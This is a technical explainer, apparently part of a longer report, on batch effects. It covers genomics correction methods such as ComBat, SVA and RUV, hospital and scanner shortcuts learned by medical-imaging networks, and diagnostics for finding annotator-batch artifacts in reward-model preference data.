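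As an example, suppose one gene is measured in two batches, each with two healthy and two tumour samples. σ_g is 1, so the standardised scale is the same as the original.

| | Healthy, before | Tumour, before | Healthy, after | Tumour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| June | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

Tumour readings are 2 higher than healthy-tissue readings in both batches, so β_g is 2. The March batch is 1.5 below the common level and the June batch is 1.5 above it. Suppose the average June shift over all genes is 0.5, τ² is 0.25 and δ is 1. With n = 4, ComBat gives equal weight to the gene's own estimate and the average, so γ* is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. It then subtracts 1 from the June readings and, by the same calculation, adds 1 to the March readings.

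The gap between the batches falls from 3 to 1, and the difference between tumour and healthy tissue stays at 2. With 40 samples in each batch, γ* would be 1.41 and the remaining gap would be 0.18. Shrinkage leaves too much of the batch effect in some genes and removes too much from others, but it usually reduces the error across all genes. If δ were 2 in June, ComBat would also halve each June sample's remaining distance from the level expected for its condition.

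In an early comparison of six programs, *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011) found that ComBat beat the other five on most measures. But adding a new batch changes the common level, and therefore the corrected values of all the old samples, which is awkward for a diagnostic test that doctors want to settle in advance. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues therefore added a version that leaves one reference batch unchanged and adjusts the others to match it. Another version drops δ_ig and corrects only the averages. It suits data in which the batches should differ in spread, such as a combination of uniform laboratory cells and varied patients.

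### When nobody recorded the batch

ComBat needs to know which batch each sample came from. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) instead infers unrecorded influences from the readings. Parker and colleagues write the model as

X = B·S + Γ·G + U

X is again the table of readings, this time with genes in rows and samples in columns. S contains the known conditions and B their effect on each gene. G contains the unrecorded influences, Γ is their effect on each gene, and U is independent noise. The method has to estimate G as well as its effects, which it does in four steps:

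1. Remove the condition's estimated effect from each gene and look for patterns that many genes still share.
2. For each gene, estimate the probability that these patterns affect it and the condition does not.
3. Weight the genes by that probability, extract the main patterns again, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. Include the final patterns, called surrogate variables, in the regression that compares the conditions.

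Jaffe and colleagues estimated 27 surrogate variables from their stem-cell data. After they removed the effects of these variables, the second principal component no longer followed the scan date, and the difference between two of the treatments became much clearer in individual genes. The p-value fell from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁵³ for *PAX6*, a gene that researchers expected to differ, and from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²⁸ for *OLFML1*, which had no known link to the treatment. The *PAX6* result is reassuring, but the *OLFML1* result needs an independent experiment, because a smaller p-value doesn't show whether the correction was right.

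SVA in this form can't be used on a new patient's sample, because the doctor doesn't yet know the patient's condition and wants to predict it. Parker and colleagues' frozen version keeps the gene weights and the coefficients Γ from the training data. It adds the new sample to the old ones, estimates the new sample's values of the surrogate variables, and subtracts their effects. A prediction model trained on the cleaned training data can then classify the cleaned sample.

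The frozen version significantly improved accuracy in five of nine published studies, by one to seven percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other four. The test was fairly easy because Parker and colleagues split each study at random, so the "new" samples came from the same laboratories and dates as the training data. In simulations, the benefit dropped off when the correlation between batch and outcome in the training data exceeded 0.85.

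### Genes that should not change

Another approach uses negative controls, which are genes that the researchers know the condition doesn't affect. If expression of these genes rises together in June, the disease can't be the cause. A method called RUV, short for "remove unwanted variation", extracts the shared patterns from the controls alone and removes their effects from every gene. SVA can use controls too. *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data* describes a supervised version for cases in which researchers already know which probes are controls, so the algorithm doesn't have to identify them.

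The control genes must meet two assumptions. The condition under study must not affect them, or the method will remove part of the condition's effect. They must also respond to the same laboratory conditions as the other genes, or the method will miss some of the batch effect. The second assumption is harder to check, because a control that never varies looks ideal even if it is insensitive to the reagent.

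### Too much confidence

Researchers often correct a dataset once and then analyse it as if the batches had never existed. Nygaard and colleagues show that this two-step procedure can produce false discoveries even when the correction accounts for the condition. The estimated batch effects contain errors, and each error shifts a whole batch. If one condition is more common in that batch, the error looks like a difference between conditions.

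The size of the problem depends on how unevenly the conditions are spread. For a batch with n_A samples of condition A and n_B of condition B, the effective sample size for comparing them is

ν_i = 1 / ( 1/n_A + 1/n_B )

The evidence in the whole dataset is the sum of these values, ν. Ignoring the batches and applying the same formula to the total counts gives ν₀, which is larger than ν unless every batch has the same proportions.

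One of their simulations has two batches, with one A sample and five B samples in the first and five A samples and one B sample in the second. Each ν_i is 0.83, so ν is 1.67, but ν₀ is 3. The analysis therefore understates the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of 1.8. With large samples, about 14% of unaffected genes would then be significant at the 5% level. Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't help, because ν and ν₀ grow in proportion. Nygaard and colleagues found the same excess of small p-values with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples of random numbers.

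They also reanalysed a comparison of Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. After correction with ComBat, 2,011 genes differed between the drugs at a false discovery rate of 5%, a threshold meant to limit false positives to 5% of the genes listed. When they left the data uncorrected and included batch in the statistical model, only 11 genes differed.

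Their second example is less clear. In data from the original ComBat paper, the number of significant probes fell from 1,003 to 377 when they made the same change. But the three batches had treatment and control samples in ratios of 6:2, 3:4 and 9:6, which gives a ν of 6.8 and a ν₀ of 7.2. Imbalance of this size should inflate the test statistics by only about 3%, so many of the lost probes were probably close to the threshold, or depended on something else ComBat does, such as rescaling each batch's variance.

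Researchers usually correct for batch effects with a one-step analysis, which estimates the batch effect and the difference between conditions in the same model and so accounts for the uncertainty in both.

### Too much removed

SVA preserves only the effects that the researcher names and treats every other widespread pattern as unwanted. Jaffe and colleagues demonstrated this with *RPS4Y1*, a gene on the Y chromosome. Before correction, cell lines from males had more than 256 times as much of its RNA as those from females. The difference disappeared after they ran SVA with only the treatment named, but remained when they also named sex.

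The same happened with *GSTT1*, a gene of which people can have zero, one or two copies. The uncorrected readings showed three distinct levels, and SVA erased them unless the model included the number of copies. Some cell lines had also failed to switch on *PAX6* after treatment, but the cleaned data no longer showed this. Removing such differences makes sense for researchers who want the average effect of a treatment, but those who want to know why a few cell lines don't respond need the differences. Researchers with a new question therefore have to go back to the raw data.

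### How benchmarks judge a correction

Benchmarks check whether a correction preserves biological differences as well as whether it mixes the batches, because a correction that turned every reading into random noise would mix them perfectly. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* measures how well batches mix and how well cell types stay separate, and combines the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A method that scored 1 on mixing and 0.1 on cell types would get 0.18.

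The measures of batch correction also need testing. *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences* (2026) takes real sequencing data, adds noise or removes biological signal in controlled amounts, and compares how the measures respond. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can check each measure's response against it. Nobody knows the true batch effect in ordinary data, and *Revisiting batch effect correction* (2026) still calls correction an "ill-defined" problem despite the many algorithms for it.

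### When batch and condition coincide

None of these methods can separate a batch from a condition if the two always occur together. Suppose the gene from the ComBat example had come from healthy samples only in March and tumours only in June. The readings would be 7 and 12, and the model would have to explain a difference of 5:

tumour effect + batch effect = 5

The data determine only the sum of the tumour effect and the batch effect, which is 5. A tumour effect of 2 and a batch effect of 3 fit perfectly, and so do 5 and 0, or −1 and 6. More samples would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects. Nygaard's formula leads to the same conclusion, because a batch without any samples of one condition has an effective sample size of zero.

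Even in nearly hopeless cases, software will produce a result, and it can look convincing. The Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to catalogue how the mouse genome works, reported that gene expression was more similar within a species than within a tissue. This would mean that a mouse liver resembles other mouse organs more than a human liver, which would cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, reconstructed the sequencing schedule from identifiers in the data files and found that only one of the five batches contained both species.

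After Gilad and Mizrahi-Man corrected for batch with ComBat, the samples grouped by tissue instead. But batch and species were so closely aligned that the correction also removed most of the difference between species. They therefore called the consortium's conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong". Their plot doesn't prove the opposite either, and they relied on earlier studies for evidence that gene expression generally groups by tissue.

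Current guidance therefore starts with steps to take before measurement. Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, recommend assigning samples to batches at random, balancing cases and controls across them, and keeping repeated samples from the same person in one batch. *Exposome influences* (2026), a review of research on chemical exposures and Alzheimer's disease, also recommends using standard reference materials or pooled control samples, and using ComBat, RUV and similar methods to complement good design.

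Even in the confounded example, a reference sample can separate the batch effect from the tumour effect if the laboratory measured it in both batches. If the reference measured 8 in March and 11 in June, and the batch affects the reference and the patients' samples equally, then the batch effect is 3 and the tumour effect is 2. Without a reference sample, the laboratory would have to measure some of the March and June tissue again, together in one batch.

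## What happened when medical-imaging models learned to recognise the hospital?

Genomics researchers usually correct a table of measurements before comparing groups. A reward model is more like a neural network that predicts a diagnosis from an X-ray, because it takes in the raw example and learns which details to use. Hospitals have different scanners, image-processing software and text markers, so an X-ray reveals which hospital took it. Disease rates also differ between hospitals, so a network can improve its predictions by recognising the hospital, even if nobody designed it to.

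The comparison isn't exact, because an offset shared by every response to a prompt cancels in a reward model. A reward model can therefore learn a counterpart to the hospital shortcut only in other ways, such as from the prose style of a response model or through a slope that depends on the prompt.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known case is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 new NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but the model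 could identify the source without them. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable scanners used for inpatients who couldn't travel to the radiology department. But its labels also followed a looser rule, which counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The gap therefore reflected both a real difference between patients and a difference in labelling, as a gap between two annotator pools can.

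The researchers then trained networks to detect pneumonia and measured their AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it.

| Trained on | NIH images | Mount Sinai images | Both, pooled | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

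The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, although it managed only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. A small calculation explains how this can happen. At the rates above, the pooled test set contains about 2,869 pneumonia cases and 5,519 other images from Mount Sinai, and 265 cases and 21,797 other images from the NIH. Imagine a model that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. If we compare a random case with a random non-case, there are three possibilities:

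- in 73.1% of pairs the case is from Mount Sinai and the non-case from the NIH, so the model is right;
- in 25.2% both are from the same hospital, so the scores are tied and count as half right;
- in 1.7% the case is from the NIH and the non-case from Mount Sinai, so the model is wrong.

Its AUC is 0.731 + ½ · 0.252 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on the actual test images, where the rates differed slightly.

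Pooling the hospitals' data did not visibly hurt performance in Indiana, where the pooled network scored higher than the other two. Indiana had only 39 cases, so those differences could be chance. The pooled network still did not reach the 0.931 that might have been expected there.

To test the cause, the researchers made five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

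| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on pooled images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on pooled images as the gap between the hospitals' disease rates widened. Its scores in Indiana fell, although each has a margin of error of about 0.09. When the rates were equal, the pooled score accurately predicted performance in Indiana. The hospital was just as easy to recognise in those images, but recognising it no longer helped the network predict disease.

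Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments' portable X-rays without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Broken hips and COVID-19

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for shortcuts in data from Mount Sinai. Their model detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of model identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Hospital variables like these predicted fractures better (AUC 0.89) than the image did.

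The researchers then took the 207 test images with fractures and paired them with increasingly similar patients who had none.

| Fracture and non-fracture patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and gender | 0.76 |
| Those, plus body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of those, plus scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

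After full matching, the model was no better than guessing. Matching on age and gender alone would have missed the problem completely.

This was a rather weak model, however. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers, so much of the detail about the bone may have been lost before any labels were used. A fracture detector built by another team in Australia scored 0.99 both before and after matching, though there were fewer variables to match on. That team first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. A model is apparently less likely to depend on the scanner if the fracture is clear in the image.

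The problem was more extreme with COVID-19 because, early in the pandemic, developers often took all their positive X-rays from one dataset and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks' predictions highlighted text markers and image corners as well as, or instead of, the lungs. Janizek warned that the usual corrections fail when diagnosis and data source coincide perfectly, as they do in genomics when all the tumours are in one batch. Networks trained on a second dataset, with images from a single region, also lost accuracy on outside data, so a more uniform source did not guarantee accuracy elsewhere.

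### Splitting the data by hospital

Developers can uncover some of these failures by keeping each hospital's images entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) compared this with the usual random split in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, using The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of stained tumour slides from over 140 institutions. For six kinds of cancer, a network identified the institution a slide came from with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the first network's performance. Standardising the stain colours left the AUC above 0.85.

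The researchers trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, such as mutations and cancer stage. They divided the institutions into three groups, choosing the division that best balanced each feature, and tested on one group at a time. Compared with a random split, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that were predictable with a random split, 20 no longer were. In breast cancer, the AUC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, but it hardly changed for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as whether the tumour is ductal or lobular.

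Some of the decline may have other causes. Patients differ between institutions, some mutations were rare enough for chance to matter, and seven of the 58 features remained clearly unbalanced across the groups. Still, the features that the models could still predict generally have a known effect on the tissue's appearance, as we would expect if predictions of the others had depended on the institution.

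A developer can also split the data by the wrong unit. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. An institution that supplied two cancers therefore has two codes, and splitting by code can put its images in both the training and test sets. A model that distinguishes cancer types could also learn to recognise which code an image belongs to and infer the cancer type from that.

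Splitting the training and test data by hospital gives a more realistic estimate of accuracy, but the model still has the shortcut. Removing the shortcut requires changing the data or the training.

### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Most recent work on tissue slides starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled images. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other researchers use to train small classifiers. Reward models similarly start from pretrained language models. Pretraining on images favours any structure that recurs in them, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains, so the embeddings capture stains and scanners along with biology.

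de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on small patches of tissue from five cancers and five medical centres. From the embeddings of Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer only 83.0% of the time. The researchers also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Only one model, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

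The centre also contributed to wrong diagnoses. One classifier used Phikon-v2's features to label each patch according to its nearest neighbours. When it chose the wrong cancer, the closest neighbour with that cancer came from the patch's own centre over 95% of the time. The figure would be about 20% if the centre had no influence.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a revised index and that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Kömen and colleagues conclude that better models and later corrections reduce the risk of centre-related errors but don't yet eliminate it.

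### Correcting the embeddings

ComBat, a genomics method that adjusts each batch's average and spread, can also be applied to the numbers in an embedding. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested it on six foundation models, four datasets and two ways of combining patches into a diagnosis for the whole slide. They varied the link between centre and diagnosis in training from none to complete, kept the number of slides the same, and always tested on slides where the two were unrelated. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, which is good evidence that classifiers use the centre when it predicts the diagnosis in training.

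ComBat lowered the average accuracy over these conditions in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with a mean change of −0.63 percentage points. Accuracy rose in nine of twelve combinations on lymph-node slides but fell in eleven of twelve on TCGA breast-cancer slides, by as much as 8.5 points. The averages include training sets in which centre and diagnosis coincided completely, so no correction could have separated them. The breast-cancer set was also small, with only 39 lobular tumours. Even so, ComBat isn't a safe default for embeddings.

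### Scanning the same people everywhere

Brain-imaging researchers sometimes send a few volunteers to every site for the same scan, much as a genomics laboratory measures a reference sample in every batch. If the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is 0.4 mm thicker on average in one hospital's patients than in another's, and the volunteers' readings differ by 0.3 mm in the same direction, then 0.3 mm comes from the sites and only 0.1 mm from the patients. ComBat could separate these two effects only if it were given every relevant difference between the patients. The volunteers avoid this problem because they are the same people at both sites.

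The method is expensive, and a scanner upgrade can make the measurements obsolete. It also assumes that a scanner affects patients' readings the same way it affects the volunteers'.

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) suggests that this assumption can be too simple. Hou and Huang used the same tissue scanned on five machines to learn how each scanner shifts a foundation model's embeddings. For a new slide, their method estimates the shift in one region from other regions of the same slide. It reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16.3–38.5%, leaving most of it. The estimates got worse when they used regions from unrelated slides on the same scanner instead. The shift therefore depends partly on the slide, and a single correction per scanner would miss some of it.

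### Training the network to ignore the site

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to identify the hospital from the first network's internal features. The first network learns to do its usual task while making the second one fail. If disease rates differ between hospitals, this can also remove useful medical information.

In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) tried this on unlabelled chest X-rays from the NIH and Stanford. They then froze the network, trained a pneumonia classifier on its features with NIH labels, and tested the classifier on a third dataset, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

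| Network | Accuracy at telling NIH from Stanford (guessing gives 50%) | AUC for pneumonia on RSNA images |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 98.9% | 0.780 ± 0.020 |
| With adversarial training | 85.0% | 0.724 ± 0.096 |

After training with an adversary, the hospital remained easy to recognise and pneumonia detection became less reliable. The figures after ± are standard deviations over only three training runs, so the drop in AUC itself could be due to chance. Bouaziz and Chebouba treat RSNA as a new hospital, but its organisers took the images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them. On Stanford images the AUC rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but that test set had just eight pneumonia cases. The experiment shows that an adversary can leave in place much of the information that identifies the hospital, but it provides little evidence about diagnosis at an unfamiliar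 hospital.

Fine-tuning the foundation model itself has produced better results. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, trained ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. All ten improved, and their average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The researchers, most of whom work for the company that developed the method, also report a 43% gain in performance, but that figure comes from the models' ranks on three benchmarks. The underlying scores rose much less, from an average of 54.9 to 56.6 on 63 tasks such as grading tumours and predicting survival. Unlike ComBat in most of Carretero's tests, fine-tuning at least didn't make the models less useful.

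The evaluation included lymph-node images from five Dutch centres that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of these images formed clusters that partly matched the centres (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match) but did not match whether the tissue contained cancer (0.00). After fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.01 for centre and 0.67 for cancer. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to disregard the site even for new hospitals, although clusters only indirectly measure a classifier's diagnostic accuracy there.

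## Which batch-effect diagnostics work on preference data?

Most batch-effect diagnostics in genomics and imaging look for differences between the batches themselves, such as brighter readings in June or X-rays that can be traced to their hospital. In preference data, how similar two batches look doesn't determine whether their labels favor the same kinds of responses. Several of the borrowed diagnostics don't use the labels, but a reward model learns whatever predicts the winner, so a diagnostic needs them to find out whether the model would learn different things from the two batches.

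### Which collection variables changed together?

The easiest check is to cross-tabulate the collection variables, which would have exposed the problem in Spielman's gene-expression data. For each preference label, the developer records the annotator pool, interface version, prompt source, response models and date. The developer then takes each pair of variables and counts the labels for every combination of their values. If a combination has no labels, it may be impossible to separate the effects of those two variables at all.

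A nearly empty combination is almost as bad. Suppose two pools supplied 10,000 labels through two interfaces:

| | Interface 1 | Interface 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 4,900 | 100 |
| Pool B | 100 | 4,900 |

Nygaard's formula gives an effective sample size of 98 for comparing the pools within each interface, or 196 in total. A balanced design would reach the same total with 784 labels, less than 10% of the 10,000 used here.

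The table should show the number of annotators as well as the number of labels, because 2,000 labels in a cell may come from only three people. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators label texts differently, notes that a dataset can match the population overall while many of its batches have annotators only from majority groups. A difference between groups' labels may then partly reflect which texts each group saw.

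The table can only show what was recorded. HH-RLHF came from about 115 annotators, but its public release doesn't identify who gave which label. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for varied preferences, therefore uses it as a "relatively preference homogeneous control case". That description is reasonable for what researchers can observe, but HH-RLHF's annotators may have disagreed as much as those who labeled other datasets.

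### Can a classifier recognise the batch?

A source classifier shows whether the text reveals where a pair came from. The developer should first delete placeholders and other giveaways, as Suh and Chang did, and keep all of an annotator's pairs on the same side of the train–test split. Otherwise the classifier may recognise a person instead of a batch. It is then worth training three separate classifiers, because their results mean different things:

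- **Prompts only.** High accuracy means that a reward model could apply one batch's slopes to some prompts and another's to others.
- **Responses only.** The input should be the difference between the two responses' representations, since a style that both responses share cancels in the score.
- **The reward model's internal representations.** These show whether the information survives training. The starting model needs the same test, because pretrained models already represent the source.

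None of the three shows whether the labels conflict. All four combinations are possible:

| | Same slopes | Different slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier succeeds | The same people judge coding questions in March and recipes in April | Red-teamers reward refusals, and visitors to a public website punish them |
| Classifier fails | Two similar pools judge random halves of the same data | Two pools with opposite tastes judge random halves of the same data |

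The bottom-right case is the dangerous one for a developer who relies on the classifier, because the classifier will score 50% even though the reward model will learn a compromise that suits neither pool.

Suh and Chang found that the more easily a classifier could tell two datasets apart, the worse a model that imitated the users of one performed on the other. But those models predict what users will write, and nobody has shown the same relationship for models that predict what people prefer.

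A developer can check whether the labels differ between batches by training the classifier twice, once with the winner of each pair marked and once without. If the mark makes the batch easier to recognise, the labels differ. For example, if the two pools with log-odds of +1 and −1 for formatting judge random halves of the same pairs, the classifier's log loss is 0.693 without the mark. With the mark, it falls to 0.582, because anyone who chose the formatted answer probably belongs to pool A. Mutual information is symmetric, so a reward model's log loss would fall by the same 0.111 if it were given the pool as an input.

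This test fails where it would be most useful, when the prompt alone identifies the batch with certainty. The label then can't improve the guess, whatever the annotators prefer. Arena and HH-RLHF come close to this, so comparing their labels requires either shared items or an assumption about how preferences carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

A classifier can predict the batch from the reward model's representations even if the score doesn't depend on the batch. To test whether it does, a developer could rewrite Arena prompts in the style of HH-RLHF without changing the request, then check whether the score gap between the same refusal and the same compliant answer changes.

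### Testing whether slopes differ

A regression can make that assumption explicit. For batch k, let

P(first response preferred) = σ( λ_k + Σ_j (β_j + s_jk) · Δf_j )

Here Δf_j is how much more of feature j the first response has, β_j is the common slope, s_jk is how far batch k's slope differs from it, and λ_k is the batch's order bias. The developer fits the model with and without the s_jk terms and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. With twelve features and two batches, a value above 21 would be significant at the 5% level if all labels were independent. Each annotator gives many labels, so they aren't independent, and it is safer to resample whole annotators or to give each annotator their own slopes, as Movva and colleagues did.

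*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human feedback encourages, offers a descriptive version. It reports how strongly people's choices favour each trait, where 0 means no tendency either way. (MultiPref, in the first column, is a dataset labelled by both crowdworkers and experts.)

| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
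| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 95% intervals extend at most about 0.03 either way, so these differences aren't sampling noise. The difference for politeness plausibly reflects taste, but the figure for bold text in PRISM probably doesn't, because answers under PRISM's 50-word limit rarely contain bold text. The regression should therefore estimate slopes only from pairs that differ in the feature.

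Even a real difference in slopes between batches can come from carelessness or discarded ties, which change all of a batch's slopes by roughly the same factor. If pool A's slopes for formatting, length and refusals are 0.8, 0.4 and −1.2, and pool B's are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, pool B may just be half as reliable. The developer should therefore fit one multiplier per batch before testing individual features. A positive multiplier can't explain a reversed sign on one feature.

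Omitted features, such as the quality of a joke, are harder to deal with. Measurement quality can also vary between batches. If a language model detects politeness less accurately in Portuguese, annotators in the Portuguese batch will seem to care less about politeness.

Ghafouri and colleagues also raise the possibility that groups interpret the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychometricians call the absence of such differences measurement invariance. They test it with differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups respond differently to an item even when they have the same level of the trait it measures. The slope regression is closely related to that test, but it can't distinguish annotators who value warmth more from those who think the question was about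 warmth. Researchers can only tell them apart by asking what they thought they were judging.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a method, SGShift, that can narrow down hundreds of candidate features. It starts with a model trained on one source and finds the smallest set of features whose weights must change to make the model accurate on another. SGShift did well on partly synthetic data with known shifts. A developer could apply the same idea to preference pairs, but the smallest set isn't necessarily the correct one. If length and list structure rise together, the method may select either.

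### Holding out a whole batch

In a leave-one-batch-out test, the developer trains on every batch but one and measures accuracy on the one left out. The developer then compares that accuracy with the result from a random split with the same number of training pairs. In imaging, this kind of test exposed models that depended on the hospital.

A drop in performance can have causes other than conflicting preferences. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides such losses into three parts: the new data contain more of the hard examples seen in training, the relationship between features and labels has changed, or the examples are unlike anything in training. Only the second is a conflict between labels, and a developer can estimate it only from examples that either source could have supplied.

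An extra training run removes much of the ambiguity about why accuracy drops on a held-out batch. Suppose a reward model scores 72% on a random split and 64% on a held-out batch. The developer trains another model on the same number of pairs from the held-out batch and tests it on that batch's remaining pairs. If it scores 66%, about six of the eight points come from harder or noisier pairs and two from a failure to transfer. If it scores 72%, harder or noisier pairs don't explain the drop. If the batch is small, all the models in the comparison have to be trained on fewer pairs.

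Stable accuracy isn't proof of safety either. Suppose the training batches have a slope of 1.5 for formatting and the held-out batch has a slope of 0.5. The model still picks the formatted answer every time, which is right 62% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. But it is far too confident, so its log loss is 0.768, worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. Optimisation depends on the size of score differences, so the test should include log loss.

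Like any comparison of batches, the test also misses artifacts that all the batches share, so it helps to define batches in several ways and hold each out in turn. Verhoeven and colleagues held out only annotators.

### Searching automatically for surface shortcuts

The regression needs a list of features, and people tend to list the ones they already suspect. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for features in text classification. GPT-4o reads small groups of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. UNMASK removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests each remaining pattern's association with the label on 70% of the data and again on the other 30%. It then edits the pattern out of real examples and checks whether a trained model's prediction changes.

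They also applied the search, though not the editing stage, to RewardBench 2, the benchmark that asks a reward model to find the correct answer among several. The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of the stated outcome with the pattern divided by the odds without it:

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
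| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

Despite the odds ratio of 6.4, long responses in Focus were wrong only somewhat more often than a random response, 82% of the time compared with 75%, since there are three wrong answers to each right one. Most Focus responses were apparently long, so the pattern mainly identifies the few short ones as more likely to be right. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that there may be no surface signal there, or only one that their code can't express.

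The search doesn't identify what caused a pattern. Long answers could lose in Focus because the benchmark's makers produced wrong answers by adding irrelevant material, because a wordy model wrote the wrong answers, or because concise answers really are better. All three would give the same odds ratio. Repeating the test on the other 30% of the data rules out most coincidences, but an artifact will also replicate because both parts come from the same collection.

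Some patterns may not be artifacts. Refusals often include an apology, and refusing is the correct response to many of the safety prompts. In the subset of questions with several correct answers, responses that named a Harry Potter house were chosen more often. The simplest explanation is that one of the questions called for the name of a house, though Ravuru and Srivastava call the pattern topic-specific annotation noise.

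Because they didn't test a reward model on RewardBench 2, the results also don't show that any model uses these patterns. Their work on film reviews illustrates the gap. Words such as "superb" strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 patterns they could test changed the classifier's prediction when they edited it out. (The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so other words presumably still conveyed it.)

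The search is most useful as a source of features for the slope regression. Since each pattern is code, a developer can run it on every batch and check whether its slope changes. A phrase that predicts winning only when a particular model wrote the response is a good candidate for an artifact.

### Control pairs of equal quality

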